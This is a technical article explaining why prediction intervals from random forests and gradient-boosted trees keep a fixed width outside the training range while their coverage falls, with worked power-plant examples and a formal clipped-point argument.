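# Prediction intervals from random forests and gradient boosting outside the training range: why width stays fixed while coverage falls

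## Prediction intervals, coverage and inputs outside the training range

Random forests and gradient boosting are widely used to predict a number from a table of measurements. Both combine many decision trees, and both can give each prediction a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. Suppose an engineer fits such a model to the cooler hours in a power plant's records, then uses it to schedule output for a heatwave hotter than any of those hours. The model's 95% interval is about as narrow as the one for a mild afternoon, even though those hours contain no data on how the plant runs in such heat.

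Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, built a test of this kind. They used the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2014), which holds 9,568 hourly observations of one plant at full load between 2006 and 2011. Each observation pairs the response, the plant's electrical output, with four features (air temperature, air pressure, humidity and exhaust vacuum). An input is one full set of feature values. They drew the training data from the coolest 75% of hours and the test data from the hottest 25%. A feature's training range runs from its smallest to its largest value in the training data.

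### Intervals, coverage and width

A prediction interval is a range, computed for one input, that should contain the true response with a stated probability. It differs from a confidence interval, which concerns an average. Alakuş, Larocque and Labbe (2021), in *RFpredInterval*, write the response as

$$Y = g(X) + \epsilon$$

where $g(X)$ is the mean response at input $X$ and $\epsilon$ is the error of a single observation. A confidence interval is a range for $g(X)$; a prediction interval is a range for $Y$, so it has to be wider.

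In an invented example, the estimated mean output at 15 °C is 458 megawatts (MW) with a standard error of 1 MW, and output in single hours varies around the true mean with a standard deviation of 4 MW. With roughly normal errors, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 456 to 460 MW. The 95% prediction interval combines both sources of error, giving a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.1$ MW, and runs from about 450 to 466 MW. More data can shrink the confidence interval almost to a point, but the prediction interval will still extend about 8 MW to either side because hourly output will still vary around the mean.

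Coverage is the share of true responses that fall inside their intervals. For $n$ test points with responses $y_i$ and intervals from $l_i$ to $u_i$, it is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. This is an average over all the test inputs (statisticians call it marginal coverage), and it can look fine while the intervals fail badly somewhere. Conditional coverage is the probability of a hit at one given input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the gap with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be right for none of the patients under 25.

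The same thing can happen at the power plant. Take 1,000 test hours, of which 960 are mild and 40 are hot. If the intervals contain the true output in 948 of the mild hours and 2 of the hot ones, overall coverage is 950 out of 1,000, which matches the nominal 95%, even though coverage in the hot hours is only 5%.

Barber and colleagues cite earlier work proving that no method can guarantee 95% coverage at every input for every possible data distribution unless its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input (leaving aside single values that occur with positive probability). Without some assumption of smoothness, the response could jump at exactly the input being predicted. A weaker requirement is 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to issue 99.5% intervals to everyone, since the misses then amount to at most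 5% of any such subgroup even if they all fall in it. Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no method meeting this requirement for all distributions can do essentially better. Even a guarantee at every input would cover only inputs that the training distribution can produce, which excludes the heatwave. In practice, people who test intervals compute coverage separately for a handful of groups and report the worst one.

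The width of an interval is its upper end minus its lower end. Width and coverage are only informative together, because an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the response but is useless, while an interval 1 MW wide will usually miss it. If two methods have equal coverage, the one with narrower intervals is more informative. To compare widths across datasets with different units, Lawal and colleagues divide the average width by the range of the response. They also use the Winkler score, which combines width and coverage, with lower scores being better. An interval's score is its width plus, if it misses the response, $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the response to the nearer end, where $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate. At the 95% level, $2/\alpha$ is 40, so an interval from 436 to 452 MW scores 16 if it contains the true output and $16 + 40 \times 6 = 256$ if the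 true output is 430 MW.

The engineer can read the interval's width from the forecast immediately but can measure coverage only after the true outputs arrive. Width is therefore the only property of the interval that could serve as a warning when the engineer has to make a decision.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A regression tree cuts the space of inputs into cells and predicts one number in each. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, describe the standard procedure. The algorithm starts with a single cell that holds all the training data. It considers cuts on the available features, each placed midway between two neighbouring data points, and picks the cut that most reduces the variance of the responses within cells. In symbols, it maximises

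$$\mathrm{Var}(A) - \frac{N_L}{N}\mathrm{Var}(A_L) - \frac{N_R}{N}\mathrm{Var}(A_R)$$

where $A$ is the cell, $A_L$ and $A_R$ are its two parts, and $N$, $N_L$ and $N_R$ count the training points in each. It then repeats the search inside each part and stops when a cell holds too few points to divide. The final cells are the leaves, and the prediction in a leaf is the average response of its training points.

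This example tree is grown on eight invented hours of data, with temperature as the only feature. Output over the eight hours has a mean of 464.5 MW and a variance of 228.75. A cut at 14 °C reduces the variance within cells to 46.5, the lowest of any single cut. Further cuts at 8 °C and 20 °C produce four leaves.

| Leaf | Training hours | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| below 8 °C | 486 MW at 4 °C, 482 MW at 6 °C | 484 MW |
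| 8 to 14 °C | 474 MW at 10 °C, 470 MW at 12 °C | 472 MW |
| 14 to 20 °C | 460 MW at 16 °C, 456 MW at 18 °C | 458 MW |
| 20 °C and above | 446 MW at 22 °C, 442 MW at 24 °C | 444 MW |

The tree predicts 458 MW at 15 °C because 15 falls between the cuts at 14 and 20. The last leaf has no upper edge, so the tree predicts 444 MW at both 23 °C and 38 °C.

A single tree is unstable because changing a few data points can move its cuts. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging the predictions of many trees. Each tree gets its own random sample of the training data, and the algorithm considers only a random selection of the features at each cut. Biau and Scornet report that the R package randomForest defaults to 500 trees and a third of the features per cut for regression. If three trees predict 458, 466 and 459 MW for the same hour, a forest of those three predicts 461 MW.

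Gradient boosting also uses many trees but builds them in sequence, so that each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. In the least-squares version from Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), the model starts from the average response. The algorithm then computes the residuals (true response minus current prediction), fits a small tree to them, adds that tree's output to the model, and repeats with the new residuals.

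For the eight hours above, the starting prediction is 464.5 MW at every temperature. If each tree makes only one cut, the first cuts at 14 °C, adding 13.5 MW below that temperature and subtracting 13.5 MW above it. The second tree, fitted to the remaining errors, cuts at 20 °C, adding about 2.3 MW below and subtracting 7 MW above. For an hour at 23 °C, the model now predicts $464.5 - 13.5 - 7 = 444$ MW. Real models run for hundreds of rounds and usually multiply each tree's output by a small learning rate, so that each tree has only a small effect on the prediction.

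Both procedures, as described, produce one number per input, so getting an interval takes a further step. Conformal prediction is one of many methods for this, and a popular one. It sets the width from errors on held-out data and guarantees average coverage if the new data are exchangeable with the held-out data, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order.

### How new data can differ from training data

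Covariate shift is a change in how often inputs occur while the relation between input and response stays the same. In a milder version of the power-plant test, Lawal and colleagues assigned each hour to the training pool with a probability that fell as temperature rose, and used the remaining hours for testing. Both pools spanned the full temperature range, but the test pool was hotter. The density ratio, which is how much more likely an input is in deployment than in training, rises smoothly with temperature here. An hour one standard deviation warmer than average has a density ratio about 4.5 times that of an average hour.

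Covariate shift alone can greatly reduce average coverage. In the example with 960 mild and 40 hot hours, the intervals covered 98.75% of the mild hours and 5% of the hot ones. If half the hours were hot, average coverage would drop from 95% to about 52%, even with the same intervals and the same plant. In this example, though, the training data include some hot hours for the model to learn from.

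Extrapolation is prediction at inputs where the training distribution has no data, as in the heatwave. Such inputs may lie beyond the training range of some feature, or they may combine features in a way the data don't cover. For example, a hot and humid hour can fall in a gap in the data even if the records contain equally hot hours and equally humid ones. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) point out in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that the training distribution does not determine the mean response outside the support of the inputs (roughly, the region where that distribution can produce data). Two plants could behave identically up to 26 °C and quite differently above it, and their cool-weather records would look the same. Any prediction for 38 °C therefore rests on an assumption, stated or unstated.

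Conditional shift is a change in the relation between input and response. Lawal and colleagues study a model that converts readings from a low-cost air-quality sensor on a city road in Italy into carbon monoxide concentrations. They trained it on hours before 1 December 2004 and tested it on the hours after. Winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor changed what a given reading meant, but checking the inputs alone would have revealed little of this change, because on any single feature at most 1.6% of the later hours fell outside the training range.

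Extrapolation is a separate case from covariate shift and conditional shift. Covariate shift assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, and conditional shift assumes that it changes, but without training data in a region there is no baseline for either claim. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that the training distribution is compatible with any relation outside its support, so the size of the change in relation there is not well defined.

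Real deployments often combine these problems. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studies models that estimate the exchange of carbon and water between land and air. The measurements come from 207 towers, mostly in North America and Europe, and the models must predict for places without one. The current baseline product in this field uses XGBoost, a gradient boosting program. Climate differs between sites, which shifts the inputs. Soil and undergrowth also differ but are only partly recorded, so the relation between the recorded inputs and the response changes too. To separate the two kinds of shift, Fries and colleagues measure the shift in inputs by how well a classifier can tell training inputs from test inputs. They measure conditional shift by how much the prediction error grows after reweighting the test data to match the training inputs, using only the region where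 training and test inputs overlap. They use "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, even if the relation also changes, which is looser than the definition above.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The width of a good prediction interval should reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the response that more data would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true function and could be reduced with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

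In the earlier 15 °C example, the 4 MW scatter of single hours is aleatoric and the 1 MW standard error is epistemic. The standard error covers only part of the epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish approximation uncertainty, about whether the fitted model is close to the best one of its type, from model uncertainty, about whether that type can represent the truth. A tree with a flat last leaf could be very close to the best available tree and still be badly wrong at 38 °C.

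Whether "more data could reduce" the uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal example. Inputs take the value 0 or 1, and every training point sits at 0, where the responses are fair coin flips. At 1 the response equals a hidden bit that has no effect on anything at 0. A million more observations at 0 leave the response at 1 as uncertain as before, whereas one observation at 1 removes the uncertainty. The power plant is less extreme, since physics connects its behaviour at 24 °C and 38 °C. But a model that does not include that physics cannot use the connection, and ten more years of data from cool hours would improve the heatwave forecast much less than data from a few hot afternoons.

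A model's reported epistemic uncertainty does not necessarily grow as inputs move away from the training data. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, list the idea that it must among the misleading implications of the usual way of separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They also show that researchers have used "epistemic" for several different quantities, some based on the density of the data, some on information and some on variance. The engineer knows less about the plant at 38 °C than at 15 °C, but whether the model reports more uncertainty at 38 °C depends on how it computes that uncertainty.

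## Why the interval stops changing beyond the last split, and how fast coverage falls

An ordinary random forest or boosted model gives the same uncertainty estimate at 38 °C as at the highest temperature in its training data. In the tree grown earlier on eight hours of plant records, the last split is at 20 °C, so an hour at 38 °C lands in the same leaf as the hottest training hour, at 24 °C. Anything computed from that leaf is therefore the same for both hours. A short proof extends this result to hundreds of trees and many features.

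### The clipped-point argument

For each feature $j$, let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the lower and upper ends of its training range. The clipped point $c(x)$ of an input $x$ is the input that results from moving each out-of-range value back to the nearest end of its training range:

$$c_j(x) = \min\{\max\{x_j, a_j\},\, b_j\}$$

In the eight-hour example, 38 °C clips to 24 °C, −3 °C clips to 4 °C, and 15 °C stays where it is.

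At each branching point, a tree tests whether one feature is below a threshold $t$ and sends the input left if it is and right if it isn't. Suppose the threshold lies inside the training range, so that $a_j < t \le b_j$. If $x_j$ is above $b_j$, then $x_j$ and its clipped value $b_j$ are both at or above $t$, and both go right. If $x_j$ is below $a_j$, then $x_j$ and $a_j$ are both below $t$, and both go left. If $x_j$ is in range, clipping leaves it alone. In every case $x$ and $c(x)$ take the same branch. They then face the same next test, take the same branch again, and end in the same leaf. (Some software tests "at most $t$" instead of "below $t$". The condition is then $a_j \le t < b_j$, and the argument is otherwise identical.)

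None of this depends on the responses, the depth of the tree or the reason for choosing a cut, so it applies to every tree in an ensemble. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) writes the prediction of an ensemble of $T$ trees as a weighted sum with one leaf per tree:

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t f_t(x)$$

Here $f_t(x)$ is the value of the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $t$. The weight $\eta_t$ is typically $1/T$ in a forest and includes the learning rate in a boosted model, which may also add a constant starting value. Since $x$ and $c(x)$ reach the same $T$ leaves, $F(x) = F(c(x))$. The variance of the $f_t$ across trees is also the same at the two points, and so is any quantile of the training responses in those leaves. If both ends of an interval depend on the input only through the leaves it reaches, then

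$$l(x) = l(c(x)), \qquad u(x) = u(c(x))$$

and the width is the same too. The common ways of building an interval from trees differ in how they set this width, but most of them meet that condition. Models that put a linear function or a Gaussian process in each leaf do not, and neither do trees with oblique cuts, which test a weighted combination of features; *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) combines oblique cuts with Gaussian-process leaves.

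The output usually becomes constant before the edge of the training data. As *On the reduction of negative-weight events in MC@NLO with Machine Learning techniques* (2026) points out, a boosted sum is constant as long as the input stays in the same leaf of every tree, and it generally jumps when the input crosses into a different leaf. The same is true of a forest's average. As one feature increases with the others fixed, the last possible jump is at the highest threshold that any tree uses for that feature. In the eight-hour tree, this threshold is 20 °C, four degrees below the hottest training hour.

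freerangestats.info's *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (2016) demonstrates this on simulated data. The training set has 100 points with $x$ running from about 1 to 100 and responses scattered around the line $3 + 0.3x$ with a standard deviation of 1. A single tree makes its last cut at 84 and predicts 31 for everything above it. A random forest and an XGBoost model fitted to the same data also go flat, while a linear regression continues upward. At $x = 150$, the largest value in the test, the true line has reached 48.

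### Where tree algorithms place their thresholds

The argument requires each cut to separate the smallest and largest training values of its feature. Any cut with at least one training point on each side does this, because if some training value is below $t$, the smallest is too, and if some training value is at or above $t$, so is the largest. The premise can therefore fail only if an algorithm can make a cut with all its training points on one side.

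A standard regression tree cannot split outside the range of its training data, because it cuts midway between two neighbouring data points, a rule that Biau and Scornet give as a way of breaking ties. The same limit applies to a forest, since each tree is trained on a random sample of the data and each node uses only part of that sample. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) concludes that a forest's extrapolated value stays close to the value of the nearest training samples.

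Extremely randomised trees pick their thresholds at random instead of searching for the best one, but the thresholds still fall within the range of the training data. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes each threshold as a uniform draw from the smallest value in the node up to, but excluding, the largest. Perfect random tree ensembles, a related method, place the cut at a random point between two training points with different responses, according to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021). BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small trees, also keeps its cuts inside the range in standard implementations. In *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference*, Wang, He and Hahn (2022) attribute BART's overly narrow intervals outside the data to this restriction. They argue that BART's predictions far from the data should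 ideally follow its prior, the uncertainty it starts with before seeing any data.

XGBoost needs a closer look. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe an exact search, which tries every cut in the sorted training values, and an approximate one, whose candidate cuts run from the smallest training value to the largest. Both give any group of training points the score $Q = G^2/(H+\lambda)$, where $G$ and $H$ are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss over the group and $\lambda$ is a penalty on complexity. The gain from a cut compares the scores of its two sides with the score of the undivided group, less a second penalty $\gamma$:

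$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(Q_{\text{left}} + Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{whole}}) - \gamma$$

If the right side is empty, its score is zero and the left side's score equals the whole group's, so the gain is $-\gamma$. This is never positive, so a split that leaves one side empty never improves the fit.

Missing values create an exception. At every cut, XGBoost learns a default direction for points that lack the feature, so it can send every recorded value left and every missing value right. Both sides then hold training points, even though the threshold lies above all the recorded values. The 2022 version of XGBoost's *quantile.cc*, which prepares candidate cuts for the histogram version of the search, included such a threshold. If the largest training value is $v$, the file adds a final cut at $v + |v| + 0.00001$, which a comment describes as "a value that is greater than anything".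 New data can still exceed it. For a largest temperature of 24 °C, the cut is at 48.00001 °C, which even a severe heatwave won't reach. For a feature that never rose above zero in training, the cut can be as low as 0.00001. Any reading above that would follow the branch meant for missing values, while its clipped point would not.

Cuts of this kind occur in real models. A Stack Overflow question, *xgboost plot tree binary feature interpretation*, describes a tree that tests whether certain features are below −0.00000095, although those features are always 0 or 1. The data were in a sparse matrix, a format that usually leaves out zeros, and Chen and Guestrin's algorithm treats left-out entries as missing. The threshold therefore probably separates the ones from the left-out zeros. Such a cut adds only one step to the output, which is constant again past the extra threshold.

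LightGBM, another boosting program, groups the training values of each feature into bins and considers cuts only at the boundaries between bins. It also requires a minimum number of training points in each leaf, which Lawal and colleagues tuned between 5 and 40. Both sides of a cut therefore contain training points, so the premise holds unless one side again consists entirely of missing values.

Rounding can affect a numerical check of the argument. XGBoost stores its thresholds as 32-bit numbers, while databases and R usually work with 64 bits. As tidymodels' *float precision* explains, a point exactly on a threshold can then go left in one system and right in the other. A clipped point lies exactly on the edge of the data, where a threshold may also lie, so a model exported to a database could send it down a different branch from a point further out.

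### What forests and boosted models can predict

Forests and boosted models both go flat, but the levels at which they can do so differ. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write a forest's prediction as a weighted average of the $n$ training responses:

$$\hat{Y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, Y_i, \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x) = 1$$

An average lies between its smallest and largest members, so $\min_i Y_i \le \hat{Y}(x) \le \max_i Y_i$ at every input. *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals* (2023) derives the same bound from the fact that a forest averages its trees. The bound applies to the point prediction. If a method adds a margin on either side of that prediction, the interval can extend beyond the range of the training responses by at most that margin.

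Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts of corn yields in Iowa, which have risen over the years as plant breeding and farming methods improved. A forest can never forecast a yield above the highest one in its training data, even when the trend suggests a record. For 2015, the forest's root-mean-square error was slightly more than 10% higher than that of a linear regression. This limit may not explain the whole difference, since they also note that the weather in some years was hotter and drier than in any training year.

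The bound is sometimes useful. *ForeCal* (Nigam, 2024) uses a forest to correct a classifier's probabilities and relies on the bound to keep the corrected values between 0 and 1. Nigam notes that boosting and neural networks can predict values outside the training range of the response and would need a further step to prevent this.

A small example shows how boosting gets outside. Suppose the plant's records contain three hours and no hour that is both hot and humid.

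| | Dry | Humid |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 480 MW | 460 MW |
| Hot | 460 MW | no data |

Boosting with one-cut trees and no learning rate starts from the average, 466.7 MW. The first tree cuts on temperature (a cut on humidity would reduce the error equally well) and brings the prediction to 470 MW for cool hours and 460 MW for hot ones. The next tree cuts on humidity, adding 5 MW to dry hours and subtracting 10 MW from humid ones. The model now predicts $460 - 10 = 450$ MW for a hot and humid hour, below every response in the training data. Further rounds lower this towards 440 MW, because the model adds the full effect of heat to the full effect of humidity. A forest trained on the same three hours cannot predict less than 460 MW.

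Ghosal and Hooker (2021), in *Generalised Boosted Forests*, study a model between these two types, the sum of a constant and two forests, where each forest corrects the remaining errors. Their responses are binary or counts. In the binary case, with an overall success probability of $p_0$, the first forest's output must lie between $-1/(1-p_0)$ and $1/p_0$ on the log-odds scale. If $p_0$ is one half, the predicted probability after that forest can't go below 0.12 or above 0.88. The second forest widens these limits but doesn't remove them. In simulations, the 95% confidence intervals had 0% coverage for some extreme true signals, which Ghosal and Hooker attribute to the limits and to variance estimates too small to compensate. Those intervals were for the underlying signal, not for single responses. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so a bounded output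 can ruin coverage even without extrapolation.

Boosting can predict a wider range of values than a forest because it adds up effects that the trees learned separately, but it does not extend a trend along a single feature. Beyond the last split on temperature, further changes in temperature affect neither the boosted sum nor the forest's average. In the freerangestats.info example, the XGBoost model's predictions went flat just as the forest's did.

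### Coverage as a function of distance

With the interval fixed, coverage depends only on how the response moves. In the simplest case, the interval at the edge of the training data is centred on the true mean and extends a half-width $w$ to either side. Single responses vary around their mean with normal noise of standard deviation $s$. Beyond the edge, the mean changes at a constant slope $b$, so at distance $d$ it has moved by $bd$ while the interval has stayed put. The response is inside the interval if its noise is between $-w - bd$ and $w - bd$, which has probability

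$$\text{coverage}(d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w - bd}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-w - bd}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The sign of the slope makes no difference. The table uses a slope of 2 and two noise levels, with $w = 1.96s$ in each case so that coverage at the edge is 95%.

| Distance past the edge | Coverage with $s = 1$ (width 3.92) | Coverage with $s = 0.5$ (width 1.96) |
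|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

Coverage falls slowly at first, then steeply. It is close to one half at $d = w/b$, where the mean reaches the end of the interval, because the first term of the formula is exactly one half there and the second is negligible. This distance is 0.98 for $s = 1$ and 0.49 for $s = 0.5$.

Coverage therefore falls sooner when the data are less noisy. Halving the noise halves the width of a well-calibrated interval, so the true mean moves outside it after shifting half as far. This is a problem in practice because a narrow interval with correct coverage on familiar data is usually a reason to trust a model. To keep 95% coverage at $d = 2$ with $s = 1$ and the same centre, the half-width would have to grow from 1.96 to about 5.6.

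In the eight-hour example, output falls by about 2.2 MW per degree. The last leaf predicts 444 MW, which is about right at 23 °C, the average temperature of its two training hours. With the 4 MW noise assumed earlier, and ignoring uncertainty in the mean, the half-width is 7.84 MW. Because the prediction is flat above 20 °C, coverage has already fallen to 91% at 24 °C, inside the training range. It falls to 62% at 26 °C, 21% at 28 °C and 3% at 30 °C. At 38 °C the mean output is 411 MW, but the interval still runs from about 436 to 452 MW, so coverage is practically zero.

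The coverage of a whole test set depends on how far out its inputs lie. For any noise value, the response stays inside the interval over a stretch of distances of length $2w/b$. By symmetry, half of this stretch lies outside the training range on average, so the area under the coverage curve from the edge outwards is exactly $w/b$. If test inputs are spread evenly from the edge to a distance $D$ well beyond $w/b$, average coverage is therefore about $w/(bD)$. With $w = 1.96$ and $b = 2$, this gives 49% for inputs up to 2 units out and 20% for inputs up to 5 units out. Both tests use the same model and intervals, so a coverage figure from outside the training range is hard to interpret without knowing how far out the test inputs were.

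Lawal and colleagues observed the mechanism in a dataset on the heating needs of buildings. They trained on designs with glazing of up to 25% and tested on designs with 40%. Averaged over buildings, a quantile forest and a conformal method based on boosted trees both predicted 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. Coverage of the tree-based intervals was between 0.02 and 0.04. By the formula, a gap of 2.6 kWh/m² lowers coverage to 0.02 if the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.65 and the interval has the matching width. This comparison is rough because both the gap and the noise vary between buildings. In a dataset on the water resistance of yacht hulls, where resistance rises steeply just past the training range, every tree-based method had a coverage of 0.00.

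### When a constant interval still covers

The formula applies to a straight line, but in general, coverage at $x$ is the probability that a response at $x$ falls inside the interval computed for $c(x)$. If the response has the same distribution at $x$ and $c(x)$, coverage is the same at both, however far apart they are. If only the mean differs, a small shift lowers coverage only a little. With normal noise and an interval that covers 95% at the edge, coverage stays above 90% as long as the mean has moved by less than about 0.65 noise standard deviations.

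Coverage at the clipped point may already be below 95%, because the guarantee holds only on average across inputs. Ghosal and Hooker found low coverage near the edges of their simulated data and attributed much of it to an edge effect, in which most of the training points that influence a prediction there lie closer to the centre, where the signal is weaker.

**A response that levels off.** Zhang and colleagues simulated a response that depends on several features in different ways. One of them, $Z$, adds $10Z$. They trained a forest on values of $Z$ between 0 and 0.8 and tested it on values between 0 and 1, and its errors were relatively large above 0.8, where the mean response rises by a further 2. Another feature, $x_2$, adds

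$$\frac{4}{1 + e^{-20(x_2 - 1/2)}}$$

which climbs steeply around 0.5 and then levels off. If the training values of $x_2$ had stopped at 0.8 instead, the mean would have changed by only about 0.01 between 0.8 and 1, and a constant interval would have been almost exactly right. More generally, if the total change past the edge never exceeds $L$, coverage never falls below the value the formula gives for a shift of $L$. With $s = 1$ and $w = 1.96$, a limit of 1 keeps coverage at 83% or more at any distance.

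Outside its training sample, the random forest in *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) predicts the largest or smallest radius it gives within that sample. Four of the planets to be predicted were heavier than any in the sample, whose upper limit was about 20,000 Earth masses. Radius hardly changes with mass among giant planets, so the flat prediction may be close to the truth for those four. Any such accuracy would come from the physics of giant planets, since the forest's prediction would be flat however radius varied with mass.

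Coverage can also fall faster than the formula suggests. In the same simulation, the first feature adds $0.1e^{4x_1}$ to the response. Extending its slope at 0.8 in a straight line gives a rise of about 2 between 0.8 and 1, but the actual rise is 3. Even if the mean stays level, a 95% interval covers only 67% of outcomes if the standard deviation of the noise doubles past the edge.

Five of the features in that simulation have no effect on the response. Moving one of them out of range leaves the distribution of the response unchanged, so coverage stays the same as at the clipped point. This holds even if some trees split on the feature, because those splits have the same effect beyond the edge as at the edge. But the training data can't show whether a feature is also irrelevant outside their range. A model of braking distances trained only on days above freezing might show almost no effect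 of air temperature, and it would then give the same interval for an icy road.

When several features are out of range at once and their effects are additive and roughly linear, the total shift is $\sum_j b_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the signed distance of feature $j$ past its edge. Suppose $s = 1$, $w = 1.96$, and two features each shift the mean by 1. Either shift alone would reduce coverage to 83%. Together they reduce it to 48% if they push in the same direction, while in opposite directions they happen to cancel and coverage stays at 95%. The clipped point also combines the most extreme training value of each of these features, and no training hour may have come close to that combination, so the interval there can be wrong even before any distance is added.

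A point can be in range on every feature and still be a combination that the training data lacks, like the hot and humid hour in the three-hour table. Clipping does not move such a point, so the argument does not compare it with any point in the data. Wang and colleagues use a local definition that covers these cases. In each tree, they draw the smallest box containing a leaf's training points, and they call a new point exterior if it falls in the leaf but outside the box. The same point can be exterior in some trees and interior in others. Within a tree, an exterior point has the same output as the nearest point of the box. But that nearest point differs from tree to tree, so the ensemble's output may not match its output at any training point, and its interval may be wider or narrower than those nearby.

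Coverage then depends on which assumption the model makes. Suppose that, for the hot and humid hour, a forest predicts 460 MW and a boosted model with one-cut trees predicts 440 MW, each with a margin of 7.84 MW, and that the noise is again 4 MW. If heat and humidity have additive effects, the true mean is 440 MW, so the boosted interval covers 95% of outcomes and the forest's covers about 0.1%. If humidity makes no difference on hot days, the true mean is 460 MW and the two figures swap. Both possibilities fit the training data equally well. Wang and colleagues are interested in this problem because it arises when estimating treatment effects. If everyone in a group received the treatment, predicting how they would have fared without it means predicting for a combination that is not in the data.

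Suppose a model trained on plants A, B and C must predict for a new plant, D. If the software codes the trained plants as 1, 2 and 3 and D as 4, D follows the same splits as C and receives C's interval. If it codes D as 0, D receives A's interval. If each plant instead has its own yes-or-no feature, D has "no" for all of them, a combination absent from the training data even though each value is in range. A tree that splits on A and then B puts D in C's leaf, while one that splits on C and then A puts D in B's leaf. Under either coding, the interval covers D's output only to the extent that D resembles the plants whose leaves it shares.

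Sometimes the new category is not among the features. Lawal and colleagues trained models to predict the remaining life of aircraft engines whose compressors were wearing out, then tested them on a set that also included engines with failing fans. The type of fault was not an input, and the sensor readings of the two sets overlapped widely. The models therefore gave an engine with a failing fan the same interval as an engine with a failing compressor and similar readings. That interval is right only if engines with those readings have about the same remaining life under either fault.

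## Intervals built from training responses and residuals

Most methods for building prediction intervals from tree models use training responses or residuals. A quantile regression forest uses the training responses in each leaf, and an out-of-bag interval uses the forest's errors on points that some of its trees did not train on. Two boosting methods instead fit separate trees to predict the ends of the interval or its width. In all these methods, the interval depends only on which leaves the input reaches, so it is the same at 38 °C as at the clipped point, 24 °C. The methods differ in how wide the interval is there, what that width measures and whether the interval can extend past the training responses.

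A small forest on the eight hours of plant data puts numbers on this. It has four trees. Each trains on six of the hours, and each leaf must hold at least three, so every tree has only one possible cut. (Forests usually sample with replacement, but leaving out two hours per tree keeps the arithmetic short.)

| Tree | Hours left out | Cut | Prediction below the cut | Prediction above the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
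| 1 | 4 °C and 16 °C | 15 °C | 475.3 MW | 448.0 MW |
| 2 | 6 °C and 18 °C | 14 °C | 476.7 MW | 449.3 MW |
| 3 | 10 °C and 22 °C | 14 °C | 479.3 MW | 452.7 MW |
| 4 | 12 °C and 24 °C | 13 °C | 480.7 MW | 454.0 MW |

At 15 °C and above, the forest predicts the average of the last column, 451 MW. Below 13 °C, it predicts 478 MW. Eight hours are too few for a 95% interval, so this forest's intervals have a nominal level of 80%.

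### Quantile regression forests

An ordinary forest keeps only the average response in each leaf. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, keeps all the responses and uses them to estimate the whole distribution of $Y$ at an input. The trees themselves grow exactly as before. To predict at $x$, the algorithm finds the leaf that $x$ reaches in each tree and divides a weight of 1 equally among the training points in that leaf. Averaging over the trees gives each training point a weight $w_i(x)$, which is large if the point often shares a leaf with $x$. The estimated distribution is

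$$\hat F(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, \mathbb{1}[\,Y_i \le y\,]$$

and its $\tau$-quantile $\hat Q_\tau(x)$ is the smallest $y$ at which $\hat F(y \mid x)$ reaches $\tau$. A 95% interval runs from $\hat Q_{0.025}(x)$ to $\hat Q_{0.975}(x)$.

In the four-tree forest, an hour at 24 °C shares its leaves with the four warm hours, whose outputs were 442, 446, 456 and 460 MW. Each of those hours gets a weight of one quarter. The 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile, 442 MW, to the 90% quantile, 460 MW. An hour at 38 °C reaches the same leaves, so it has the same weights and the same interval.

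The bound on a forest's point prediction also applies to both ends of this interval. Since $\hat F(y \mid x)$ reaches 1 at the largest training response, no quantile can be higher than that response, and none can be lower than the smallest. If every response that can occur at $x$ lies outside the range of the training responses, coverage at $x$ is exactly zero, at any nominal level and with any number of trees. With normal noise, an occasional response could still fall inside the interval, so coverage is never exactly zero, but the difference is too small to matter in practice. In the heatwave, the mean output is 411 MW, which is 31 MW below the smallest training response. With the 4 MW noise assumed earlier, that is nearly eight standard deviations.

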